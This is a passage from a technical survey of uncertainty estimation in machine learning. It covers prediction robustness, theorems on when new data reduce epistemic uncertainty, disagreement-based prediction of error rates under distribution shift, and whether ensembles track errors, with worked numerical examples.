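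Rejecting the altered recordings made sense here because the classifier was right on only about 54% of them, close to chance. With a milder change, the detector might reject many recordings that the classifier could have labelled correctly. A classifier that generalised to the new sampling rate would make most of the rejections unnecessary, so the classifier's accuracy under shift affects how useful the detector is. The results support using separate methods for detection and uncertainty and testing them together on the task itself.

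### Robustness of a single prediction

Robustness usually describes a whole model, for example how much accuracy it keeps under distribution shift. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) applies the term to a single prediction. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much uncertainty there is, while the paper's "robustness quantification" measures how much the learned probabilities could change without changing the predicted label.

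Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, give a formula for one version. Let Δ be the learned probability of seeing the input's features together with the predicted label, minus the probability of seeing them with the runner-up. Then

robustness = Δ / (1 + Δ)

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest proportion of some other distribution that must be mixed into the learned one to change the prediction. Suppose a model is 90% confident in one of two labels for two different inputs, and the features of the first have a probability of 0.1 and those of the second 0.001. Δ, the difference between the two labels' joint probabilities with the features, is 0.08 for the first input and 0.0008 for the second, so the robustness is about 0.074 and 0.0008. The model is equally confident in both predictions, but a much smaller change in the distribution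 would overturn the one for the rarer input.

They compared both approaches on 14 small tabular datasets. For each approach, they rejected the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. With a simple probabilistic classifier, a second version of robustness, which perturbs the model's individual parameters, did best on six datasets. When they used only 50 training examples and corrupted a fifth of the feature values to create a shift, that version did best on nine.

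Combining robustness with uncertainty brought small gains. In the 2025 paper's breast-cancer example, average accuracy rose from 0.9968 with uncertainty alone to 0.9978 with both. Across the 14 datasets, combining the two measures gained at most 0.014 over the better one alone and lost as much as 0.025. In the 2026 paper, the largest gain was about 0.014 with the simple classifier and only 0.002 with a tree-based one. The average can understate the practical benefit, since in the breast-cancer example, combining the measures more than halved the remaining errors when the system rejected about 10% of cases.

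The two papers report tests of the combination only on data without an added shift. They also compare two ways of ranking predictions, neither of which makes the model more accurate. Their results therefore don't show how much combining better OOD generalisation with better uncertainty estimates would help.

### What one score can hide

A joint score may not show which ability is weak. Model A's area of 0.042 could also belong to a model that is wrong 8.4% of the time and orders its cases at random, or to one that is wrong 29% of the time and orders them perfectly. An engineer would need to improve the first model's uncertainty estimates and the second model's accuracy.

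The objection is sound, but researchers can meet it by reporting the parts as well as the total. For error-retention curves, one can give the model's error on all cases and divide the area by what a random order would produce. A ratio of 1 means that the uncertainty is no help, and lower values are better. The figures from the Shifts benchmark give these results:

| Task and model | Error on all cases | Area under the curve | Area relative to a random order |
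|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, single model | 4.67 | 2.32 | 0.99 |
| Temperature, ensemble | 4.00 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Driving, RIP-BC | 65.2 | 10.6 | 0.32 |
| Driving, RIP-DIM | 56.7 | 15.2 | 0.53 |

The ensemble improved both accuracy and ordering, whereas RIP-BC beat RIP-DIM only because its ordering was better. The errors are in different units, so they can be compared only within a task.

Separate detection results can also matter. In the precipitation task, confidence had a slightly better joint score than mutual information (58.2 against 57.0, where higher is better), but mutual information was much better at detecting shifted data (AUROC of 0.83 against 0.66). A team that looked only at the joint score would choose confidence and might not notice that mutual information detects shift better.

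Testing on a mix of familiar and shifted data can also hide a failure. If a model makes most of its errors on shifted inputs, an uncertainty score can do well on the mix just by ranking every shifted input as more uncertain than every familiar one, even if it can't identify which shifted inputs the model gets wrong. To test whether it can, researchers have to draw a separate curve for the shifted data.

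## Which new data reduce epistemic uncertainty

The case for studying the two subjects together relies on the claim that suitable new labels both correct predictions and remove epistemic uncertainty. Most authors build the second part of this claim into their definition of epistemic uncertainty by calling it reducible. How useful the link is in practice depends on which data reduce the uncertainty, because some data are harder to collect than others. For example, an engineer can easily record more ordinary car journeys but may have to stage an unusual one.

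Mucsányi and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data "sampled from the right distribution", meaning one that also covers the underrepresented inputs they want collected. These inputs have to be realistic. For example, a driving model does not have to label images of random noise. Other papers are less specific. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, says only that epistemic uncertainty is expected to shrink with more training data.

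*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this looser version is false in general. Young traces that version to a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, who described epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can explain away.

### Two regions and a hidden coin flip

In Young's counterexample, the input and the label can each be 0 or 1. A hidden fair coin flip, J, determines the rule. The label at input 1 equals J, while the label at input 0 is a coin flip independent of J. All training data come from input 0, and the learner has to predict the label at input 1.

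A learner that knows this set-up but not J gives each label at input 1 a probability of one half, so the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Anyone who knew J would be certain of the label, so all of this uncertainty is epistemic. Samples from input 0 are coin flips that carry no information about J, so even a million more of them would not reduce the uncertainty. A single label from input 1 reveals J and removes all of it. This is Young's Theorem 1.

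The earlier objection to Li and colleagues' narrowing-posterior argument was based on the diagonal dataset, which has the same structure, so the theorem is a formal version of that objection.

### The value of one label from the unseen region

Theorem 2 adds noise, so that the label at input 1 differs from J with probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.1. The probability of label 1 is then 0.9 if J is 1 and 0.1 if J is 0. These happen to be the probabilities that the face model and the jacket model gave to "A", so the uncertainties are the same too. Write h(p) for the entropy of two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p. Before the learner sees any label from input 1, its epistemic uncertainty there is

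h(0.5) − h(0.1) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats

It stays at 0.368 however many ordinary samples arrive. Now suppose the learner gets one label from input 1, and the label is 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that J is 1 rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The probability that the next label at input 1 is also 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The epistemic uncertainty is now

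h(0.82) − h(0.1) = 0.471 − 0.325 = 0.146 nats

A label of 0 would have had the same effect by symmetry. One label has removed 60% of the epistemic uncertainty. A second label reduces it to 0.021 nats if it agrees with the first, but returns it to the original 0.368 nats if it disagrees. On average, 0.083 nats remain after two labels and 0.041 after three.

Young also shows that, in general, the average epistemic uncertainty after k labels from input 1 is at most ρᵏ, where ρ = 2√(ε(1 − ε)). With ε = 0.1, ρ is 0.6, so at most about 0.006 nats remain after ten labels. Noisier labels bring ρ closer to 1, so the bound falls more slowly with each label. Ordinary samples do not reduce this uncertainty at any noise level.

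### Rare and counterfactual samples

Young's Corollary 2 covers the case in between, where a share η of the ordinary samples come from input 1. With c for the starting value of 0.368 nats, the average epistemic uncertainty after n samples is at least

(c/2) × (1 − η(1 − 2ε)²)ⁿ

So at least c/4 remains as long as nη(1 − 2ε)² is at most ½. With ε = 0.1 and a share η of 1 in 1,000, at least 0.092 nats remain after up to 781 samples.

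This gives a way to separate rare samples from counterfactual ones. Young uses neither term, so applying the result to them is an interpretation. The training distribution does produce rare samples, which gives them a small but positive share. A counterfactual sample has a share of zero if the distribution cannot produce its combination of factors at all. The bound of 0.092 is loose, and in such a small example one can work out the exact averages:

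| Ordinary labelled samples | Epistemic uncertainty, share of 1 in 1,000 (rare) | Epistemic uncertainty, share of zero (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 781 | 0.234 | 0.368 |
| 3,000 | 0.074 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.368 |

On average, it takes about 1,650 ordinary samples to match the effect of one label from input 1 when the share is 1 in 1,000.

Results can differ a lot from these averages because sampling is random. There is a 46% chance that none of the first 781 samples comes from input 1, in which case the learner's data look just as they would if input 1's share were zero. A combination missing from a finite training set may therefore be either rare or impossible under the training distribution, and the labels alone don't show which. This matters for what to do next, because drawing more samples from the same distribution will eventually produce the combination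 only if it is possible.

Unlabelled data greatly reduce the labelling needed to learn from rare samples. The table assumes that someone labels every sample, but a pool of 1,000 unlabelled samples contains about one from input 1, and an engineer who could pick it out would need only that label. In experiments by Tamkin and colleagues, networks benefited in this way when they selected their own training images from a pool in which one image in twenty had a mismatched background. A pool collected from the same distribution contains no samples from inputs whose share is zero. Someone has to create those samples, as crowd workers did when they rewrote film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues.

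Young's construction is an extreme case, because the labels at input 0 carry no information about the labels at input 1. By contrast, day and night images of a street show the same kerbs and lane markings, so labelled daytime video probably carries some information about driving at night. The theorem shows that ordinary data can be useless in an unseen region, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

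### Three kinds of uncertainty instead of two

Many researchers measure epistemic uncertainty as mutual information and also define it as the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. Theorem 3 shows that the measure and the definition can conflict. In the noise-free construction, all 0.693 nats of uncertainty are epistemic by the measure, but no amount of training data reduces them, so they are not epistemic by the definition. If all uncertainty is either aleatoric or epistemic, they would then have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero.

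Young's solution is to say which data the engineer is able to acquire. Whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on both the uncertainty and the available data, and epistemic uncertainty splits in two. More samples from the same distribution remove the sample-reducible part. The mechanism-reducible part goes away only if the engineer changes where the data come from. Here is how the split applies to the driving and office examples:

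| Kind of uncertainty | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | A pedestrian lost in a dark patch of a camera image | No further images of the same kind |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | Night driving, when one training drive in ten thousand took place at night | More ordinary drives, slowly, or extra night drives |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Person A in person B's jacket, when nobody in the office ever swaps jackets | A staged photograph |

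The distinction between the two kinds of epistemic uncertainty assumes that we can collect unlimited samples. In theory, uncertainty about a rare type of sample is entirely sample-reducible, because enough ordinary data will remove it. But if that type makes up 1 in 1,000 samples and we can collect only a few hundred, most of the uncertainty will remain. Collecting different data is then the better plan for both kinds.

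### Why ordinary data can raise the epistemic term

Theorem 4 gives the exact value of any new observation Z. Let D be the data so far and Y the label the learner wants to predict. On average, Z reduces the epistemic uncertainty about Y by

I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

The first term is how much information Z gives about J, and the second is how much Z would still give once Y is known. The formula follows because Y and Z together give the same information about J in whichever order one learns them. For one noisy label from input 1, the terms are 0.368 and 0.146, and their difference of 0.222 is the drop worked out above.

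If the second term is larger than the first, the observation raises the epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's examples, J and Y are independent coin flips and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, knowing J would not help to predict Y, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. After the report, knowing J would reveal Y, so the epistemic uncertainty is ln 2. The total uncertainty is ln 2 both times, so the observation turns aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without making the prediction better or worse.

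By Corollary 3, if ordinary data carry no information about J, the first term is zero, so the data can only leave the epistemic uncertainty unchanged or raise it. In the two-region construction they leave it unchanged. Young demonstrates a rise with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Two candidate processes are identical between −3 and 3, where all the training points lie, so those points cannot show which process is right. Beyond that range the second process produces larger swings, and at input 4 its amplitude is 1.25 times that of the first.

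Young drew 2,000 sets of training points for each of ten random seeds and calculated the epistemic uncertainty at input 4. It rose each time the number of training points doubled, from 0.0115 nats with 2 points to 0.0145 with 32. At input 8 it was higher, at 0.1155 nats, but did not visibly change. The formula predicts an increase there too, though far too small to measure.

The rise occurs because training points near 3 constrain the curve just beyond 3. If they suggest a height of 1 at input 4 under the first process, they suggest 1.25 under the second. Without data, both processes predict a height of zero on average, with a wide spread. The training points move the two predictions apart and narrow each one, but they don't help the learner tell which process is right.

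Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove that ordinary data never raise the lowest expected loss a Bayesian learner can achieve, provided its assumptions about how the data arise are correct. In their set-up, where samples are independent once the model is known, the part of the loss due to not knowing the model cannot rise either. Epistemic uncertainty rises in Young's experiment because only the choice between the two processes counts as epistemic. The height of the curve is also unknown, but the training points narrow it down, so epistemic uncertainty would fall with more data if the whole curve counted as the unknown model. Only data from outside the training range could remove the part that rises.

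Young turns Corollary 3 into a statistical test. If the epistemic uncertainty clearly falls as ordinary data accumulate, those data must carry some information about J. The test gave no false alarms in ten runs on the two processes above, and it detected the fall in all ten runs on a pair of processes that also differed within the training range. A flat result doesn't show that the data carry no information about J, because the fall may be too slow to detect. A rise can also be temporary. With two processes that differed in how quickly their curves vary, the epistemic uncertainty at a moderate distance rose until there were about 12 training points and then fell.

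The test requires the exact epistemic uncertainty, which one can calculate only for a known list of candidate models. Engineers who train ordinary networks have no such list, and Young uses separate theorems to argue that ensemble disagreement is not a safe substitute.

Corollary 4 applies the formula to choosing data. A common rule in active learning uses only the first term, picking the observation that reveals the most about the model. Suppose a driving model has high epistemic uncertainty about snow-covered signs and about pedestrians at night. A labelled image of a snow-covered sign may reveal a lot about the model, but it doesn't help someone who needs the model for summer nights. Subtracting the second term removes information that is irrelevant to the prediction of interest.

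### Whether "reducible" always meant reducible by some data

One objection is that this reads the definition too literally, since most researchers would say that epistemic uncertainty only has to be reducible in principle by some data. One label from input 1 would qualify. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, because the definition agrees with the measure again if any data may count. But researchers can then no longer use the definition to decide which data to collect, and specifying which data count means returning to the three kinds.

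Young's main reply is that people's methods still follow the literal definition, whatever they would say if asked. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same distribution. Researchers validate estimates of epistemic uncertainty by showing that the estimates shrink as the dataset grows. Deep evidential regression, a method from 2020, has this shrinkage built into its formula.

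The point about validation is good, because the correct epistemic uncertainty in the two-region construction is constant, so an estimate that shrank with more ordinary data would pass the check despite being wrong. The point about sampling is less fair to active learning as people usually practise it. In Young's construction, the learner is most uncertain about input 1, so active learning would request the label it needs. It fails only if the pool contains no such inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues also avoid the contradiction, because they ask for data from underexplored regions.

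The idea that reducibility depends on the data source is older than Young's proof, as Young acknowledges. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, asked "What does 'reducible' actually mean?" and concluded that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty is absolute. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, argue that the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility are separate. For instance, disagreement between human annotators comes from the data and usually counts as irreducible, but clearer guidelines can reduce it.

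*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) comes closest to Young's result. It defines reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty once new data arrive, which can be calculated only after specifying how those data will be collected and how the model will learn from them. It treats mutual information as only an estimate of the fall that unlimited data would bring, and this estimate can be very inaccurate. Young's noise-free construction is about as bad a case as possible, since the mutual information is 0.693 nats but the fall from unlimited ordinary data is zero. If the new data are sampled at input 1 instead, the estimate is exactly right. Young adds a proof that the usual definition and measure conflict, and derives rates that show how useful each source of data is.

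### Doubts about the two categories

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) questions the categories themselves. Its first example is a learner that has narrowed its options down to two models, one certain that the label is 0 and the other certain that it is 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many models remain plausible, even though the learner can only guess the label. The learner in Young's noise-free construction is in the same position, so Theorem 3 depends on measuring epistemic uncertainty by mutual information rather than by the number of plausible models.

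New data can be new facts about an existing input as well as new inputs. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the next train leaves but doesn't name the station. Given only the question, many answers are possible, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask which station the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. More training examples would not help, wherever they came from, because the missing information concerns this one case. Similarly, a LiDAR reading can settle whether there is a pedestrian in a dark patch of a camera image.

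Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an experiment with twelve methods in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. An engineer deciding where to collect data would choose almost the same inputs with either estimate, including inputs that will always be ambiguous.

They recommend starting from the task and the specific source of the uncertainty, and treating "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as rough labels. This fits well with Young's result, since a named source such as "no swapped jackets in the photographs" suggests what data to collect.

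### Uncertainty that no data remove

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies uncertainty about a network's weights that remains even when the data cover every kind of input. It remains because different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, reorders the weights but doesn't change the output.

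A network with more neurons than it needs can represent the same function in more ways. Suppose the right function needs one neuron that outputs max(x, 0), with an input weight and an output weight of 1. A larger network can replace this neuron with two. If both weights are √0.3 in the first and √0.7 in the second, the neurons contribute 0.3 and 0.7 of the output, and their sum is still max(x, 0). The squared weights add up to 2 in both networks, so the usual penalty on large weights doesn't favour either one. The same is true of any other split into two positive parts that add up to 1.

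Rügamer proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, the posterior over the weights stays spread out along these divisions even with unlimited data. In experiments with up to 16,384 samples, the variance of the predictions shrank towards zero as data accumulated, while the variance of the weights remained. Mucsányi and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that epistemic uncertainty vanishes only if a "model" means a function rather than a list of weights.

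Young calls this setting a dual of the two-region construction. In the two-region construction, uncertainty about the prediction persists because the data come from the wrong region, and one suitable label removes it. In Rügamer's setting, uncertainty about the weights persists wherever the data come from but doesn't affect the predictions, so someone who only wants correct labels can ignore it. It does matter for procedures that use the weights directly, such as methods that protect the weights important for an old task while a network learns a new one. In Rügamer's experiments, the extra variance distorted the estimates of which weights were important and made such a method change them too little.

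### When the model class does not contain the right rule

All the results so far assume that the right rule is among the models the learner considers. If it is not, the model class is misspecified. Mucsányi and colleagues count uncertainty about the choice of model class as epistemic, but set misspecification aside for the rest of their textbook. They note that most methods for estimating uncertainty also leave out misspecification.

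The learner in Young's construction would fail if it wrongly assumed that labels are coin flips at both inputs. It would still give each label at input 1 a probability of one half, but it would class all 0.693 nats of uncertainty there as aleatoric. Under that assumption, observing a label at input 1 would provide no information, so the learner would have no reason to request one, even though a single label would remove the uncertainty.

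Authors disagree about whether the resulting error is reducible. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that some define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model in the chosen class still gets wrong, so the error counts as irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard choosing a better class as another way to reduce uncertainty, which makes the error epistemic. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) proposes three ways to relate misspecification to epistemic uncertainty.

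Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that the usual estimates count such errors as aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. When a network learns to predict both a value and the amount of noise around it, any systematic error in the value looks like noise and inflates the aleatoric estimate. They trained an ensemble on points from a curve that is hard to learn and almost free of noise on the left, and simple but noisy on the right. On the left, the ensemble missed the curve but reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. Anyone who relied on these estimates would have stopped collecting data there, although more data would have helped.

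The model class in Jiménez and colleagues' experiment was flexible enough to represent the curve. They blame regularisation, which keeps a network's predictions simple so that it can learn from limited data. They argue that the resulting bias deserves more attention than misspecification in the strict sense, because large networks can represent almost any function.

Misspecification changes the value of new data. Suppose the true rule is y = x², without noise, and the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With unlimited data, a model restricted to straight lines fits y = 1/3, with a mean squared error of 0.089. It then has no epistemic uncertainty left and treats the whole error as noise, although the data contain none. Extending the data evenly up to x = 2 changes the best line to y = x + 0.5. The prediction at x = 2 improves from 0.33 to 2.5 (the true value is 4), but the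 mean squared error between −1 and 1 rises to 0.45. A model that allows quadratic curves needs only three different points from the original range to fit the rule exactly, and it then predicts correctly at x = 2 without any data from there.

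## Whether uncertainty estimates track errors on shifted data

Even if the same missing data cause both wrong predictions and epistemic uncertainty, ensemble disagreement and other current uncertainty estimates may not show which predictions are wrong.

An uncertainty estimate can track how many of a model's predictions on a new dataset are wrong, or which ones are wrong. The first helps a hospital decide whether to use the model at all, and the second helps it send the right scans to a specialist. An estimate can do the first without doing the second. Suppose two networks each mislabel 20 of 100 scans, and they share 10 of those errors. They disagree on 20 scans, the same number that each network mislabels. But the first network is wrong on only 10 of those 20, and its other 10 errors are on scans where the two networks agree.

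### Disagreement as an estimate of the error rate

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks of the same design on the same images, varying only random elements such as the starting weights. They then measured how often the two networks labelled new images differently, which can be done without knowing the correct labels. If each network mislabels a share ε of the images, the share they disagree on could be anywhere from 0 to 2ε. On three standard image datasets, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate, with the error typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

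Most of these tests used familiar data. For shifted data, the team used PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

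Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate, on average, if the ensemble of all networks that training could produce is well calibrated on the test data. Suppose 80% of these networks label an image "A" and 20% label it "B". Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If "A" is right for 80% of such images and "B" for the rest, a random network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. If a shift makes "A" right for only half of these images, the disagreement rate stays at 0.32 but the error rate rises to 0.5.

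Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call this reasoning circular. Checking that an ensemble is calibrated on shifted data requires labels for those data, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Calibration on familiar data also doesn't guarantee calibration on shifted data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more.

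Even so, the error rose almost linearly with the disagreement. Kirsch and Gal accept this pattern but conclude that calibration does not explain it. They also note that the theorem holds for a single network with calibrated probabilities. The disagreement rate therefore measures total uncertainty, including any ambiguity in the images, so a high rate doesn't show that more data would help.

### Accuracy and agreement on the line

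A related method predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, without assuming anything about calibration. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the two accuracies were plotted against each other for many models, the points often fell very close to a line, whatever the models' design, training time or amount of training data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue slides from a new hospital. Finding the line requires labelled shifted data, which engineers usually lack.

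Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do without those labels. They measured agreement, the share of inputs to which two networks give the same label, for pairs drawn from large collections of networks. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and the two lines were nearly the same:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

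Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The conversion makes the points fit a straight line better. Engineers can estimate a and b from the second equation without labels, then use them in the first.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope a of 0.870 and an intercept b of −0.239. An accuracy of 95% on familiar images corresponds to 1.645 on the normal curve. The line gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3% in fog. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

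A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others. The table shows the average gap between this version's predictions and the true accuracy, and the average gap for raw agreement used as the prediction. R² is the share of variation that a straight line explains.

| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Error of the line method (points) | Error of raw agreement (points) |
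|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| Photographs from new camera traps | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

The method did badly on the last two shifts, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. Engineers can predict this failure without labels by checking whether agreement follows a line. The competing methods that Baek and colleagues tested provided no such check. The papers differ on camera traps, where Miller and colleagues had reported a strong correlation. The matching lines also seem to occur only in neural networks. For random forests and other older kinds of model, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

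### Later tests of error prediction

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) set out to adapt the method to foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that people adjust for many tasks. It described its estimates as the best available on several distribution shifts.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that predict OOD performance, found that current methods fail when the test changes the mix of groups in the data and each group combines a class with an attribute that was strongly correlated with it. To check whether the correlation caused the failure, the benchmark also tested the methods on each class of PACS separately, which changes the mix without a strong spurious correlation. The methods did not fail there. Agreement had the highest average rank correlation of the five methods tested, with values between 0.68 and 0.92.

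A likely reason for the failure under spurious correlations is that networks relying on the same shortcut still make the same predictions when it stops working, so their agreement can't be used to detect the collapse in accuracy.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested language models on several shifted datasets. Scores on different shifts tend to rise together because better models do better everywhere, so the paper first removed the effect of performance on familiar data. The remaining correlation between two shifted datasets could be positive or negative, and the sign for the same two datasets could differ between models. A model that does better on one shift than its performance on familiar data predicts may therefore do worse than predicted on another, so engineers have to check each shift separately.

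### How training can remove disagreement

These results concern error rates for whole datasets. Young questions whether ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty at all. Theorem 5 describes a situation in which it falls to zero while the true value stays positive. In the two-region construction with 10% label noise, the argument goes as follows:

1. A network trains on many versions of the problem, each with its own hidden coin flip J. In each version it sees labels from input 0 and has to predict the label at input 1.
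2. The labels from input 0 carry no information about J, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 50% for each label. No other prediction does as well.
3. With enough training, every network in the ensemble arrives at this prediction, whatever its random seed.
4. The networks then agree, so the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero. The true value is still 0.368 nats.

In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly, half the networks would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1, like the face model and the jacket model. The trained ensemble behaves as if it had been given the blurred photograph instead, and attributes all 0.693 nats of uncertainty to ambiguity.

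Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. As the training budget rose from 10 to 30,000, the average disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats. The early value was closer to the truth only by accident, because it came from the networks' random starting weights.

The collapse matters most to someone deciding what data to collect, because the estimate suggests that no data would help, even though a single label from input 1 would remove most of the epistemic uncertainty. It does much less harm to someone who wants a warning of errors. Each network answers with 50% confidence and is right half the time, so its total uncertainty is correct. Young notes that such a predictor passes every calibration test.

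The theorem assumes that one prediction is best, that the networks can represent it and that training reliably finds it. These assumptions fit systems that learn from many related tasks how to make predictions from a new dataset. An ordinary deep ensemble trains once, on one dataset with no labels for input 1, so training doesn't push the networks towards 50% there, and their predictions may differ.

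### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

Theorem 6 covers a case closer to ordinary deep ensembles, in which many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on one example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a label of 2. Training moves w₁ to 2 but never changes w₂, because x₂ is zero. At a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each network in the ensemble predicts the random initial value of its w₂.

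In general, if the starting weights have standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at input x is

α² × (length of the part of x in directions absent from the training data)²

The correct variance depends on how much the true weights could plausibly vary. If their standard deviation is τ, the correct variance is the same expression with τ² in place of α². The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct value, where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights. With τ = 1, the ensemble gives 1% of the correct variance when α = 0.1 and 100 times the correct variance when α = 10. Engineers choose α to make training work well, so it need not match τ. Young checked the formula on ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights and 20 training examples, and the median discrepancy was 1.9%.

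The factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so the ensemble in this example still ranks inputs in exactly the right order. Flagging likely errors by passing the most uncertain 20% of cases to a specialist requires only that order. However, the order could also be wrong if the true weights vary more in some directions than in others, since the starting weights would not reflect this.

Real deep ensembles do not exactly meet the assumptions of either theorem. Their networks are not linear, their training often stops early, and several settings of their weights fit the data. Young describes them as lying between the two cases. The theorems give good reasons not to read ensemble disagreement as an amount of missing knowledge in nats, but they do not show how well disagreement ranks errors in practice.

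### Ensembles compared with one larger network

The case for ensembles rests partly on their good results under shift, including those reported by Ovadia and colleagues. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness. The ensemble's performance on OOD data depended mostly on its performance on familiar data.

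They also found that ensemble diversity, however measured, did not meaningfully improve uncertainty estimates on OOD data. Diversity was closely correlated with how much a larger single network improved on a smaller one. Perhaps networks disagree on inputs that are hard for models of their size, which a bigger model would also handle better.

Abe and colleagues' result applies to single networks that are about as accurate as the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not reproduce the benefit of an ensemble, but doubling the filters does not ensure that the network matches the ensemble's accuracy. The two results are compatible if the larger network has to match that accuracy first. An ensemble may still be the easier way to reach it, but the ensemble's good scores under shift aren't evidence that disagreement among its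 members has detected missing knowledge.

### Flagging errors on corrupted images

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared eighteen methods on ImageNet, all using the same ResNet-50 architecture. Twelve of the methods produce separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve.

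Some correlation is unavoidable, at most 0.45 by the team's estimate, because ImageNet has fewer examples of the kinds of image that are ambiguous. They got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing two unrelated methods, the entropy of an ordinary network and a Mahalanobis distance. The formula that splits the total in two therefore works poorly on real networks, even though it worked perfectly for the face model and the jacket model.

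An estimate that mixes both kinds of uncertainty can still flag errors. The benchmark measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a right one. As the team applied stronger corruptions from ImageNet-C, accuracy fell from nearly 80% to below 25%, but the AUROC stayed almost constant. They tested each level of corruption separately, so the estimates could not score well just by ranking corrupted images above clean ones. The exception was the Mahalanobis distance, which was the best at detecting corrupted images but poor at identifying wrong predictions.

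This is the best evidence that uncertainty estimates track errors, but it does not favour ensembles in particular. On clean images, most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary single network at identifying errors. The result also did not carry over to CIFAR-10, where the AUROC fell along with accuracy. The team suggest that ImageNet's training data cover such a wide range of natural images that corrupted ones differ less from what the network was trained on. Corruptions are also a fairly easy test, since they damage the evidence in an image without making a spurious cue misleading. On Tran and colleagues' eye scans, which came from a new patient population, the models still made some confident mistakes.

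### World models and features from different networks

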